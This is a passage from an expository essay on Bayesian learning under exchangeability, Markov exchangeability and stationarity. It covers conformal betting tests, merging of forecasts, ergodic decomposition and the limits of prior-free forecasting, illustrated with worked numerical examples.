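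Huttegger therefore proposes a framework, due to Kolmogorov, that treats two events as the same if they differ only by an event of probability zero. The set of failures then disappears. He acknowledges that this could look like hiding the failures even further, but says the framework follows from ignoring distinctions that finite observations cannot make.

This is a good reply about periodicity, which is a property of the whole infinite sequence, but it is less convincing about forecasts. A thousand alternating tosses are enough to show that Ada has missed something. The learner's own prior also determines which events have probability zero, so a critic who doesn't share that prior has no reason to ignore those events.

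Some failures do not depend on topology. Belot cites results that David Freedman published in the 1960s about observations with infinitely many possible values. With such observations, a learner can give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true law and still, with probability 1 under that law, become certain of a false one. This cannot happen when there are only finitely many possible values, as with a coin or a die.

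Later work has made the topological claim more precise. According to *Pride and Probability*, convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several natural classes of questions, but every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which convergence is not typical.

### Modest beliefs that deceive

Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, replied to Belot by rejecting countable additivity. This rule says that, for infinitely many mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. A learner who accepts the rule only for finitely many events can give her own failure a positive probability. Nielsen and Stewart developed this idea in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), constructing learners who give a positive probability to every topologically typical set of failures. They called these learners reasonably modest.

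Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, argue that this is not real modesty. They call a credence deceptive if, whenever it fails to converge to the truth, it converges to certainty in a falsehood. For example, an ordinary exchangeable learner is certain that the frequency of heads will settle down. If it swings forever, she remains certain, and she can't tell from her own beliefs that she is wrong.

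She at least gives such an outcome zero probability. Suppose a "modest" learner gives a weight of 0.7 to an ordinary exchangeable prior and 0.3 to an unusual one that violates countable additivity. The unusual prior assigns probability 1 to the frequency of heads swinging between 0 and 1 forever. In Nielsen and Stewart's construction, it also assigns probability 1 to a particular result for each toss. As soon as a toss comes out differently, Bayes' rule eliminates the unusual prior, and the learner becomes certain that the frequency will not swing in this way. Her initial 0.3 probability of ending up certain of a falsehood therefore makes no difference to her later beliefs or decisions.

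A learner who wants to allow that her judgement of exchangeability may be wrong would do better to give some credence to particular ways order might matter, such as the alternating pattern. She can then use data to discover such an error.

### Betting against exchangeability

Statisticians can also test exchangeability without specifying a complete alternative. In these tests, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and makes bets that would be fair if the data were exchangeable. If she becomes rich, either she was very lucky or the order carries information. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews these tests, which statisticians call conformal test martingales.

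Suppose a machine produces five rods that measure 10.1, 10.3, 10.4, 10.6 and 10.9 mm, in that order. The gambler suspects that the lengths are drifting upwards. She first gives each rod a score for how strange it is, which here is just its length. She then converts the rank of the newest score into a p-value:

p = (number of larger scores so far + u × number of equal scores, including its own)/n.

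Here n is the number of rods so far, and u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the rods are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to have any rank, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier p-values were.

Before seeing each p-value, the gambler chooses a betting function that is never negative and, to make the bet fair, averages 1 over that range. She multiplies her capital by the function's value at p. New rods longer than the earlier ones produce small p-values, so she chooses 1.5 − p. The table sets u to 0.5 each time for simplicity.

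| Rod | Length (mm) | p-value | Multiplier, 1.5 − p | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | £1.00 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 0.250 | 1.250 | £1.25 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.167 | 1.333 | £1.67 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.125 | 1.375 | £2.29 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 0.100 | 1.400 | £3.21 |

If every new rod is still the longest yet, her capital passes £100 at the fifteenth rod. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts with £1 in a fair game, and can never go into debt, has at most a 1/C chance of ever reaching £C. So if the rods are exchangeable, she has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, even if she checks after every rod and stops when she likes. The same five lengths in the order 10.4, 10.9, 10.1, 10.6, 10.3 would have left her with £0.75.

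The scores can come from almost any machine-learning method. Vovk tests a collection of handwritten digits by scoring a digit as strange if it looks more like digits with other labels than like those with its own. The gambler makes a huge profit, which is strong evidence that the order of the collection matters. Someone who trains a prediction program on such data could run the test on new cases and retrain the program when the gambler's capital grows large.

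### What the test cannot show

A gambler who fails to make money has not shown that the data are exchangeable, because she may have made the wrong bets. If the rods were getting shorter, a gambler who kept betting on 1.5 − p would lose money. She would also lose if the p-values alternated between 0.1 and 0.9, since each pair would multiply her capital by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) adds curved betting functions for such cases. One of them, 1 + (6p² − 6p + 1)/2, would multiply her capital by 1.23 at each p-value. But no finite list of bets covers every way order might matter.

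The gambler must also bet without seeing the full data. Suppose she sees every toss of a coin, and her bets must be fair whatever the coin's bias. They must then be fair for a coin that always lands heads, so she can't profit from heads, and by the same reasoning she can't profit from tails. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) proves a general version of this result for yes/no sequences. Conformal tests avoid the problem by basing each bet only on the earlier p-values, which omit part of the data and include some randomness.

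These tests also cannot always distinguish exchangeable data from i.i.d. data. Vovk shows that for infinite sequences, any valid test of one hypothesis is also a valid test of the other. For a sequence of fixed length, the two hypotheses can differ. Exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is evidence against i.i.d. tosses at the usual 5% level, since no coin produces this result with a probability above 2.52%. But the colours dealt from a shuffled pack of 500 red and 500 black cards are exchangeable, and they are certain to include 500 of each. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) notes that shuffling any dataset makes it exchangeable without making it i.i.d. Vovk's bounds limit the difference between the two hypotheses. For 1,000 yes/no outcomes, no event can be more than about 40 times as probable under an exchangeable law as under the most favourable i.i.d. one.

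No test of past observations can rule out a change that has not happened yet. After seeing a hundred green gems, a gambler betting on colours has no reason to suspect a switch at gem 101, even if one is coming. Hume's question therefore remains open after any number of successful tests.

A Bayesian whose beliefs are fully exchangeable cannot use Bayes' rule to learn from a large profit that order matters, because every hypothesis she considers possible implies that it doesn't. She gave the gambler at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, so if that happens, she can only conclude that something unlikely has occurred.

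## Can a learner still converge when each outcome depends on the last one?

A learner who expects rain to come in spells cannot treat days as exchangeable, because she can learn from the order of wet and dry days. She may still think order is irrelevant within certain groups of days, such as the days that follow rain. De Finetti introduced this weaker judgement, partial exchangeability, in 1938.

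### Groups that inform each other

De Finetti's simplest example has two coins. If they look exactly alike, a person may treat all the tosses as one exchangeable series, and if they are completely different, as two unrelated series. If they look almost alike, the order of tosses is irrelevant for each coin separately, but results from one still influence beliefs about the other, "although in an less direct manner", in the translation Fortini and Petrone give. He regarded ordinary exchangeability as a limiting case of this, according to *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021).

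De Finetti's representation theorem extends to such groups. Each group behaves like a coin with its own unknown bias, and the learner has a joint prior over all the biases. How much she can learn about one group from another depends on how that prior links their biases.

Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, mentions medical trials with men and women. Suppose a researcher thinks a drug is equally likely to have the same recovery rate in both groups or unrelated rates, and her prior for each unknown rate is uniform. Eight of the first ten men recover. By Laplace's rule, her probability that the next man recovers is 9/12, or 0.75. For the first woman, the probability is 0.75 if the rates are the same and 0.5 if they are unrelated, so her forecast is the average, 0.625.

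This influence soon fades. If 30 of the first 100 women recover, her forecast for the next woman is 0.305, compared with 0.304 without any data on men. Once the rates are fixed, the trials are independent, so the men's results matter only as evidence about the women's rate, and the women's own results are much better evidence.

The men's results are most useful when data on women are scarce. In the extreme case, every trial is of a new type, as when each patient receives a different dose, so all the evidence about the next trial is indirect. What the researcher learns depends heavily on assumptions, for example that similar doses have similar effects.

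### Counting transitions

In the weather example, the groups are the days after sun and the days after rain. Each day's weather determines the next day's group, so the learner cannot tell far ahead which group a day will belong to, whereas the researcher knows whether the next patient is a man or a woman.

Markov exchangeability deals with this by counting transitions. Probabilists call the possible outcomes states. A learner's beliefs are Markov exchangeable if she gives equal probability to any two sequences that start in the same state and have the same number of transitions from each state to each state. In the table, 1 stands for sun and 0 for rain, and the probabilities are for the earlier example, where each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 0.9.

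| Five days | 1 to 1 | 1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.00045 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.00045 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.03645 |

A learner with Markov exchangeable beliefs must give the first two sequences equal probability, however persistent she thinks the weather is. An exchangeable learner would have to give the third the same probability as the others, because it also has three sunny days, but here it is 81 times as probable. Every exchangeable learner is also Markov exchangeable, because sequences with the same first state and transition counts contain each outcome the same number of times.

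A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and never change. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, proved that a recurrent process is a mixture of Markov chains exactly when it is Markov exchangeable. A process is recurrent if it is certain to return to its first state infinitely often. For the weather, let a be the unknown probability of sun after sun and b the unknown probability of sun after rain. The probability of a sequence, given its first day, is then

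∫ aⁱ(1 − a)ʲ bᵏ(1 − b)ˡ dμ(a, b),

where i, j, k and l are the four transition counts in the order of the table, and μ is the learner's prior for a and b. As in de Finetti's theorem, the prior is a conclusion and not an assumption.

The proof cuts the record into blocks, each starting with a visit to the first state. For example, the record sun, sun, rain, sun, rain, rain, sun begins with the blocks "sun", "sun, rain" and "sun, rain, rain". Every block ends with a move back to sun, so swapping two complete blocks leaves all the transition counts unchanged. The blocks are therefore exchangeable, and by de Finetti's theorem they are independent draws from an unknown distribution over blocks. Diaconis and Freedman showed that a Markov exchangeable process whose blocks are independent draws from a single distribution must be a Markov chain.

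### States that never come back

The proof requires infinitely many blocks, so the first state must keep recurring. A learner also needs states to recur, because a state that never returns gives her no further evidence about what follows it.

Diaconis and Freedman found that, if recurrence is not assumed, a Markov exchangeable process can be a mixture of three kinds of process. The first is a recurrent Markov chain. The second passes through states that it later leaves for good, then continues as a recurrent chain. The third visits each state only a finite number of times.

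Fortini, Ladelli and colleagues (2002), in *On mixtures of distributions of Markov chains*, give a small example of a process that is Markov exchangeable but not a mixture of Markov chains. The process follows either A, A, B, A, C, C, C and so on forever, or A, B, A, A, C, C, C and so on, each with probability one half. It is Markov exchangeable because both paths start in the same state and make the same transitions in a different order. It is not a mixture of Markov chains because a chain that can move from A to A, B or C might go to C on its first move, and this process never does.

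If no state ever recurs, Markov exchangeability doesn't restrict a learner's beliefs. For example, the daily odometer readings of a car driven every day only go up, so two different records of equal length can never share all their transitions. Any beliefs about the readings are therefore Markov exchangeable, including beliefs that allow no learning. The same happens if a learner describes each day in so much detail, including its date, that no description occurs twice.

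Stationarity can replace the assumption of recurrence, including for finite sequences. *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability* (Zaman, 1986) shows that if a long finite sequence is both stationary and Markov exchangeable, a short stretch of it is nearly a mixture of Markov chains.

### One row for each state

De Finetti had suggested another way to prove the theorem, and Fortini and colleagues completed the proof. It uses a successor table, in which each state has a row listing what followed each visit to that state. Suppose the weather over eleven days is sun, sun, sun, rain, rain, sun, sun, rain, rain, rain, sun.

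| State | What followed each visit |
|---|---|
| Sun | sun, sun, rain, sun, rain |
| Rain | rain, sun, rain, rain, sun |

The table and the first day are enough to reconstruct the record. The first day is sun, and each later day is the next unused entry in the row for the previous day's weather. Shuffling a row while keeping its last entry in place gives another record with the same transition counts. For instance, if the sun row becomes rain, sun, sun, sun, rain and the rain row becomes rain, rain, sun, rain, sun, the record is sun, rain, rain, rain, sun, sun, sun, sun, rain, rain, sun.

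Fortini and colleagues proved that a process is a mixture of recurrent Markov chains exactly when its successor table is partially exchangeable, with each row as a group. The rows are therefore like de Finetti's two coins. The learner tosses the "sun coin" after each sunny day and the "rain coin" after each rainy one.

If her priors for the two coins are uniform and independent, she can apply Laplace's rule to each row separately. In the eleven days above, which ended in sun, three of the five sunny days whose next day is known were followed by sun, so her forecast of sun for day twelve is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 0.571. If the record had the same counts in both rows but ended in rain, she would use the rain row, which gives 3/7, or 0.429.

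The difference grows with more data. Suppose a record of 101 days starts and ends with sun, and the weather stayed the same after 45 of 50 sunny days and 45 of 50 rainy ones. Her forecast of sun is now 46/52, or 0.885, after a sunny day and 6/52, or 0.115, after a rainy one. Ada, who ignores order, would forecast 0.505 after either. A learner who is sure that sun and rain are equally persistent can pool the counts from sunny and rainy days, and would forecast sun after sun with probability 91/102, or 0.892.

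Imprecise beliefs can also narrow row by row. An IDM with s = 2 for each row gives the probability of sun after sun an interval of 0.865 to 0.904. The width of this interval depends on how many sunny days have a recorded next day, not on the length of the whole record. If storms come once in a thousand days, ten years of data include about four, so the interval for what follows a storm is still about 0.33 wide, while the intervals for what follows common weather have almost closed.

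In *Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains*, Fortini and Petrone (2014) prove that a learner whose beliefs are a mixture of recurrent Markov chains is certain that her forecasts after each recurring state will converge to that state's transition probabilities. As with exchangeability, this certainty is relative to her own beliefs, and her prior still has to cover the true chain.

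### What a longer memory costs

A learner with a separate row for each face can predict the device that alternates heads and tails forever. After 1,000 tosses, the last of them tails, she gives heads a probability of 0.998, whereas Ada still gives it 0.500. But suppose the device repeats heads, heads, tails, tails. Heads then follows heads half the time, and the learner's forecasts stay near 0.5 however long she watches.

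She needs to remember two tosses. If she treats the last two outcomes as a single state, each state always has the same successor, and the theorem for Markov chains applies again. In general, a process whose probabilities depend on the last m outcomes is a Markov chain whose states are strings of m outcomes, called contexts. With K possible outcomes there are Kᵐ contexts, each with its own row of probabilities to learn.

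The last column below shows the record length needed for an average of 98 visits to each context. With s = 2, an IDM interval is 0.02 wide after 98 visits.

| Outcomes, K | Memory, m | Contexts, Kᵐ | Average visits per context in 10,000 observations | Observations needed for an average of 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 196 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 313 | 3,136 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 100,352 |
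| 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.01 | 103 million |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 980 |
| 10 | 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.8 million |

At one observation a day, collecting 100,352 observations takes 275 years. Some contexts are also far more common than others, which the averages don't show. If the weather repeats itself with probability 0.9, about 19% of all ten-day stretches are entirely sunny, but a stretch that alternates perfectly, starting with sun, occurs about once every two billion days. A learner with a ten-day memory will therefore forecast well on most days long before she has filled in her table, but she will know almost nothing about what follows an unusual stretch. This matters if that is when she most needs a forecast.

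She can reduce the data she needs by linking the rows, so that observations in one context also inform her estimates for similar contexts, as with the men and women. She can also use a long memory only where she thinks it helps. If the days before a sunny day don't matter, but the length of a wet spell matters up to three days, she has four contexts instead of eight. Both methods add assumptions that the data may not support. Some processes, including many stationary ones and many that switch between hidden regimes, have no finite memory, so any table of this kind omits part of how their outcomes depend on the past.

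### Convergent forecasts without symmetry

Another way to weaken exchangeability is to drop the symmetry but keep the convergence of forecasts. The condition in Berti and colleagues' theorem does this by requiring the learner, after any history, to give every future observation, taken singly, the same probabilities. Statisticians call such observations conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.). The condition is equivalent to requiring that the forecasts form a martingale, as Battiston and Cappello (2025) explain in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, so the forecasts converge.

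The weather does not meet this condition. After a sunny day, the probability of sun is 0.9 for the next day but 0.82 for the day after that. A stationary sequence that is c.i.d. must be exchangeable, so no stationary process in which order matters can meet the condition.

Some learners can give recent observations more weight and still expect no change in their forecasts on average. Suppose a learner's forecast of heads starts at 0.5, and after each toss she multiplies it by 0.9 and adds 0.1 if the coin landed heads. Heads on the first toss moves her forecast to 0.55, and tails moves it to 0.45. She thinks these are equally likely, so she expects her forecast to stay at 0.5 on average. After any history of tosses, her expected next forecast likewise equals her current one.

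Her beliefs therefore imply that her forecasts will converge, but each toss keeps moving them unless they approach 0 or 1. So she must also believe that the coin will eventually land on the same face forever. If it actually lands heads 70% of the time, her forecast never settles and typically stays about 0.1 away from 0.7. *Some Cautionary Tales About Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule as an example of how little c.i.d. beliefs may resemble exchangeable ones.

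Requiring forecasts to form a martingale also does not determine the probabilities of combined events. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, consider components that each fail with a predictive probability of 0.1. If the learner is sure that the failure rate is 0.1, the probability that four components all fail is 0.0001. If she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, her forecast for one component is still 0.1, but the probability that all four fail is about 0.00065.

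Battiston and Cappello (2026) relax the condition further in *Limit theorems for almost conditionally identically distributed random variables*. They let the probabilities for the next observation and the one after it differ slightly, as long as the upper bounds on these differences have a finite sum. This covers readings from a gauge whose random error shrinks steadily towards a fixed level. Forecasts and the frequencies of events still converge, but they show that averages of unbounded quantities need not. Suppose an insurer faces a claim in year n with probability 1/n, independently of other years, and a claim exceeds £y with probability 1/ln y (for y above e, about 2.72). One claim in ten exceeds about £22,000, and one in twenty exceeds about £485 million. The forecast tends to "no claim", but the average payout per year sooner or later exceeds any given limit.

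Sequences of all these kinds are asymptotically exchangeable, meaning that the joint probabilities of future observations approach those of an exchangeable sequence. Dreassi and colleagues warn that this property alone guarantees very little. In one of their examples, each observation is fresh noise plus a slowly moving level. The level at time n is a random walk after n steps, divided by √n, so the levels at times n and m, with m later, have correlation √(n/m). Between times 10,000 and 10,100 the correlation is 0.995, so the observations in that stretch look like draws around a fixed mean. Between times 100 and 10,000 it is only 0.1. Because the level never settles, neither the running average nor the forecasts converge.

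## What can be learned from one long run of a stationary process?

A table of transition counts cannot fully describe a process whose outcomes depend on its entire past. But if the process is stationary, a learner can still find out a lot about it from one long record, because its probabilities do not depend on when she observes it.

### What a single run reveals

If a process is stationary, the relative frequency of any pattern of outcomes, such as sun-sun-rain, in the first n days converges to a limit on almost every run as n grows. This follows from the ergodic theorem, which George Birkhoff proved in 1931.

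The limiting frequency of an event can differ from run to run. Suppose a town has one of two climates, and a learner thinks them equally likely. Sun and rain are equally common in both, but each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.9 in the first climate and 0.6 in the second. Over a long record, the fraction of consecutive-day pairs that are both sunny approaches 45% in the first climate and 30% in the second. The learner initially gives two sunny days in a row a probability of 0.375, the average of these frequencies, which matches the long-run frequency in neither climate.

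An event is invariant if it does not depend on when the record starts. One example is the event that 45% of pairs are sunny in the long run. A stationary process is ergodic if every invariant event has a probability of 0 or 1. Each climate on its own is ergodic, so its long-run frequencies equal its probabilities. The learner's belief about the town is stationary but not ergodic, because she gives the 45% event a probability of one half.

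Her belief is a mixture of two ergodic processes. The ergodic decomposition theorem extends this to every stationary belief P. There is exactly one distribution Π over ergodic processes Q such that, for every event A,

P(A) = ∫ Q(A) dΠ(Q).

*Bayesian Inference for Stationary Data on Finite State Spaces* (von Rohrscheidt, 2017) interprets Π as the learner's prior. She could learn which Q holds from an infinite record, because the frequency of each pattern in it equals that pattern's probability under Q.

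De Finetti's theorem is a special case of the ergodic decomposition. Independent tosses of a coin with a fixed bias form an ergodic process, by the law of large numbers, and an exchangeable belief is a mixture of such processes. A stationary belief has only one ergodic decomposition, so for an exchangeable belief it must be de Finetti's mixture. Ada's ergodic components are therefore the coin-tossing processes with every possible bias, and her Π is the uniform prior on the bias.

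One run gives information about only one component of the mixture, as Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013) stress in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*. However long the learner stays in the town, she will not observe the other climate. They argue that this is no loss, because she cares about the future of the run she is in. If she wants to predict long-run averages on that run, a sample size that is enough for every component is also enough for the mixture.

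Choosing a prior is harder here than for a coin. Von Rohrscheidt calls the space of ergodic processes overwhelmingly rich, and blames this for the lack of very general models that people can apply. A learner could choose her forecasts directly instead, but Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022), in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, know of no general test for whether a forecasting rule corresponds to a stationary belief.

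### One block of length n

Knowing the frequencies in an infinite record is different from predicting tomorrow from a finite one. Suppose the learner has seen outcomes a₁, …, aₙ. Someone who knew the component Q would give the next outcome, a, the probability

Q(a₁, …, aₙ, a) / Q(a₁, …, aₙ).

The learner can estimate the probabilities of short patterns because she has seen them many times, but this formula uses the probability of the whole record. Al-Najjar and Shmaya point out that she has seen only one block of length n and none of length n + 1, so her estimates of the two probabilities in the formula may be completely wrong.

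This is not a problem if only the last few outcomes matter for predicting the next one, but often all of them do. In one of Al-Najjar and Shmaya's examples, each period's economic outcome is a noisy signal of a hidden state. If the state persists with probability 0.9 and the signal is right with probability 0.8, the next outcome is good with probability 0.540 after a bad outcome followed by a good one, and 0.701 after two good ones. Earlier outcomes also matter, but less the older they are.

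Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove that, for almost every component according to her prior, the learner's predictions merge weakly with those of someone who knows the component. This means that the gap between their forecasts, averaged over time, tends to zero. The result covers forecasts any fixed number of periods ahead, but not forecasts about the entire infinite future.

The proof compares both people with an imaginary forecaster who has seen the process's infinite past. This forecaster makes sense because any stationary process can be extended backwards without limit.

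Suppose a learner forecasts one fixed day and uncovers its past one day at a time, working backwards from the day before. Her forecasts form a martingale, so with probability one they converge to the forecast she would make if she had seen the whole past. Let gₙ be the gap between her forecast after uncovering n days and this limit.

A real learner moves forwards and predicts a different day each time. Because the process is stationary, her gap on day n has the same probability distribution as gₙ, so a large gap becomes increasingly unlikely. Large gaps can still keep occurring, because each new day may bring one of the rare histories for which n days are not enough. Maker's extension of the ergodic theorem shows that the average of her gaps tends to zero.

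The same argument applies to the person who knows the component but has seen only n days. The imaginary forecaster doesn't need to be told the component, because an infinite past already shows every frequency. On average, both people's forecasts therefore approach the imaginary forecaster's and each other.

### War and the economy

Al-Najjar and Shmaya use an example to show that stationarity guarantees no more than weak merging. In every period, war breaks out with probability 1/2. If there is peace, the economy is either good or bad, depending only on the number of peaceful periods since the last war. For instance, the first peaceful period after a war might always be good and the second always bad. The learner knows all this except the rule that links the length of peace to the economy. Her prior treats the rule as if a separate fair coin toss had fixed the outcome for each length.

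Suppose peace has just lasted five periods for the first time. If the economy would be good in a sixth peaceful period, someone who knows the rule gives probability 1/2 to war, 0 to a bad economy and 1/2 to a good economy. The learner has never seen a sixth peaceful period, so her probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If peace continues, she finds out what the economy is like in a sixth period and will get it right from then on, but she knows nothing about a seventh.

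Every length of peace eventually occurs, so she will be in this position infinitely many times, with an error of 1/4 each time. Her predictions therefore never fully merge with the truth. But these occasions become rarer. A peace of five periods first occurs after 62 periods on average, and a peace of twenty after about two million. The table assumes that her record starts just after a war.

| Periods observed | Expected number of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) forecasts | Average gap per period |
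|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000,000 | 39 | 0.00001 |

All these errors occur when peace has lasted at least as long as ever before. They do very little harm on average, but a long record does not help someone whose fortunes depend on how the economy does when peace lasts longer than it ever has.

Jackson and colleagues proved that a process that satisfies an asymptotic mixing condition has an essentially unique natural parameter, meaning one that is both learnable (through full merging) and sufficient for prediction. Sufficient here means only that, once the learner knows the parameter, observing some outcomes hardly changes her probabilities for events far enough in the future. The parameter consists of everything that the distant future of the process determines.

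Jackson and colleagues' parameter can be finer than the ergodic component. For example, a device that alternates heads and tails forever, and is equally likely to start with either, produces a stationary and ergodic process, so the ergodic decomposition does not divide it. But the first toss determines every later one, so their parameter also includes which face came first.

The war example is stationary but fails their condition. A belief that assigns probability one to a single sequence satisfies it, even if the sequence has no pattern. Stationarity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for full merging.

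Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove that the finer parameter is still weakly learnable for any stationary process with finitely many possible outcomes, but it may not be when there are infinitely many. Suppose each day's observation consists of a new fair coin toss and a list of all the earlier tosses. Each toss then appears in every later observation, so the parameter includes every toss. As in the earlier fair-coin example, the learner's predictions never approach those of someone who knows the parameter.

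### Forecasting without a prior

In 1975 the information theorist Thomas Cover asked whether a forecaster could do without a prior, using a single method that works for every stationary ergodic series of zeros and ones. He posed two versions of the problem, which Morvai and Weiss (2005) explain in *Forward Estimation for Ergodic Time Series*. In the backward version, the forecaster predicts the value on one fixed day as she sees more and more of the days before it. In the forward version, she predicts a new day each time, as a real forecaster must.

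Donald Ornstein solved the backward problem in 1978 with a method whose error tends to zero for every such process. David Bailey and Boris Ryabko showed that no such method exists for the forward problem. Bailey never published his proof and Ryabko published only a sketch, so Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998) gave a full proof in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*.

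Their proof uses a hidden counter. It starts at 0 and moves to 1 and then 2. From 2 onwards, it either rises by one or returns to 0 at each step, each with probability 1/2. The forecaster sees a zero when the counter is at 0 or 1, and a one when it is at an even number from 2 upwards. Every odd number from 3 upwards has a fixed label, zero or one, which she sees when the counter is there.

Suppose the counter is at 6. If 7 has the label one, the next outcome is a one with probability 1/2. Otherwise it is certainly a zero. An opponent who knows the forecaster's method can choose the labels in advance to defeat it. If her probability for a one, when the counter first reaches 6, is more likely than not to be at least 1/4, he gives 7 the label zero. Otherwise he gives it the label one. Either way, her forecast at that point is wrong by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/2. He does the same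 for every odd number in turn. With probability at least 1/8, the forecaster makes errors of at least 1/4 infinitely many times.

This opponent chooses the labels once and, unlike the adversary in Belot's argument, doesn't respond to what happens. The resulting process is stationary and ergodic. A Bayesian's forecasts are also a method of this kind, so they too fail for some stationary process.

Forecasters can do much better if they only need their average error to tend to zero. Bailey showed that a solution to the backward problem, applied day by day, achieves this. Morvai and Weiss found these early methods unreasonable because they use up data extremely fast, and proposed a simpler one. It takes the last k outcomes, finds every earlier occurrence of the same sequence in the record, and uses the frequencies of what came next as its forecast probabilities. Its average error tends to zero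 for every stationary process with finitely many outcomes, and so does the probability of an error above any given size.

The error itself tends to zero if the influence of the distant past fades uniformly, as it does in every chain with finite memory. This condition can fail in the war example because the forecast during a long peace depends on when the peace began, however long ago that was.

Even the simpler method is slow. To make the proof work for a series of zeros and ones, Morvai and Weiss limit k to a tenth of log₂ n, with a minimum of 1. The method therefore uses only the latest outcome until the record has about a million entries, and it needs about 10³⁰ entries to use the last ten outcomes.

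If the average error tends to zero, the error tends to zero along a set of times that includes almost all periods in the long run. However, Morvai and Weiss (2011) note in *Nonparametric sequential prediction for stationary processes* that the forecaster generally doesn't know which times these are. Morvai had earlier devised a method that forecasts at only a minority of times, though infinitely many, and whose errors at those times tend to zero. Morvai and Weiss could not find a method that does this for almost all times, and called finding one an important open problem. The learner in the war example can tell which times to exclude, because she knows when a peace has reached a length she has never seen exceeded.

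A mixture of simple models can also have a vanishing average error. Daniil Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, describes a learner who gives positive weight to every finite-memory process with rational transition probabilities. Her expected average error tends to zero for every stationary process with finitely many outcomes, even if the true process is not among the countably many in her mixture.

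We can show this by scoring each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a lower score is better. If a model has weight w, the mixture gives any record at least w times the model's probability for it. The mixture's total score can therefore exceed the model's by at most −log w. With logarithms to base 2, a weight of one in a million adds at most 20 points in total, or 0.002 per forecast over 10,000 forecasts. Models with longer memories and more accurate transition probabilities can come arbitrarily close to the average score of the true process, because in a stationary process the benefit of using observations from further back tends to zero.

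Ryabko's mixture partly answers the complaint that a Bayesian's guarantees hold only according to her own prior. Al-Najjar and Shmaya's theorem allows her to fail on components to which her prior gives zero probability. The mixture succeeds on every stationary process, although she still has to be right that the process is stationary.

### No guaranteed rate

None of these results limits how long a learner may have to wait. In 1978 Ulrich Krengel proved that the averages in the ergodic theorem can converge as slowly as we like. In *Slow convergence of Birkhoff ergodic averages*, Ryzhikov (2025) gives a short proof that works by blanking out rare but very long stretches of a process.

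For example, suppose a river's flow averages 100 units, except during dry spells, when it is zero. Each dry spell lasts 10,000 years, and together they take up 5% of all time, so the long-run average is 95. A century of records will almost always average near 100, or zero if it falls within a dry spell. A few thousand years of records would usually be just as misleading. We can add even longer dry spells that take up a smaller share of time, and repeat this without end. The river's flow is still stationary and its average still converges, but there are always later times at which the average from a typical record is wrong.

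Forecasting has the same problem. According to *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008), Paul Shields proved in 1993 that no data-compression method approaches the best possible compression at a rate guaranteed for all stationary ergodic sources, even those with finitely many symbols. Compression is closely linked to forecasting because a compressor saves space by giving short codes to the sequences to which it assigns high probability.

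Rates do exist for narrower classes. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (Han, Jiang and Wu, 2024) studies the smallest expected error that a method can guarantee for the next forecast, whichever process in the class is the true one. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected difference in logarithmic score between the forecast and the true probabilities. The table gives the paper's results and earlier ones it cites, up to constant factors.

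| Class of process | Guaranteed error after n observations |
|---|---|
| i.i.d., few possible outcomes | 1/n |
| Markov chain with two states | (log log n)/n |
| Hidden Markov process with few states and outcomes | (log n)/n |
| Renewal process | 1/√n |

In a renewal process, the waiting times between events are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Han and colleagues give the example of an insurer predicting a driver's accidents. A hundred times as much data reduces the guaranteed error by a factor of about 100 for an i.i.d. process but only about 10 for a renewal process. The method that achieves this rate for renewal processes is too slow to run on long records, and Han and colleagues don't know whether a fast method can achieve it.

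The learner can achieve these rates without identifying the process. If the weather changes only once in a million days, she can learn almost nothing about the probability of a change from a few years of records. But she can still forecast very well by expecting tomorrow to be like today.

### When the watching began, and who is watching

A learner with stationary beliefs assumes that there is nothing special about the date on which she started watching. If she had started a year later, she would have had the same beliefs about her first day. This assumption is doubtful if an event prompted the record, as when a town starts measuring its river after a disastrous flood.

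Al-Najjar and Shmaya show that this assumption can be relaxed. Their theorem still holds if the learner's beliefs can be obtained by conditioning a stationary belief on an event of positive probability. For example, if war has a probability of 1/2 in every period, she can start watching just after a war. She can also start with a new machine whose chance of failure rises with age, as long as the owner replaces every machine that fails with another of the same kind. Installations then recur throughout a longer stationary history, and she starts watching at one of them. A one-off event, such as the opening of the first market in a new product, may have no such history behind it.

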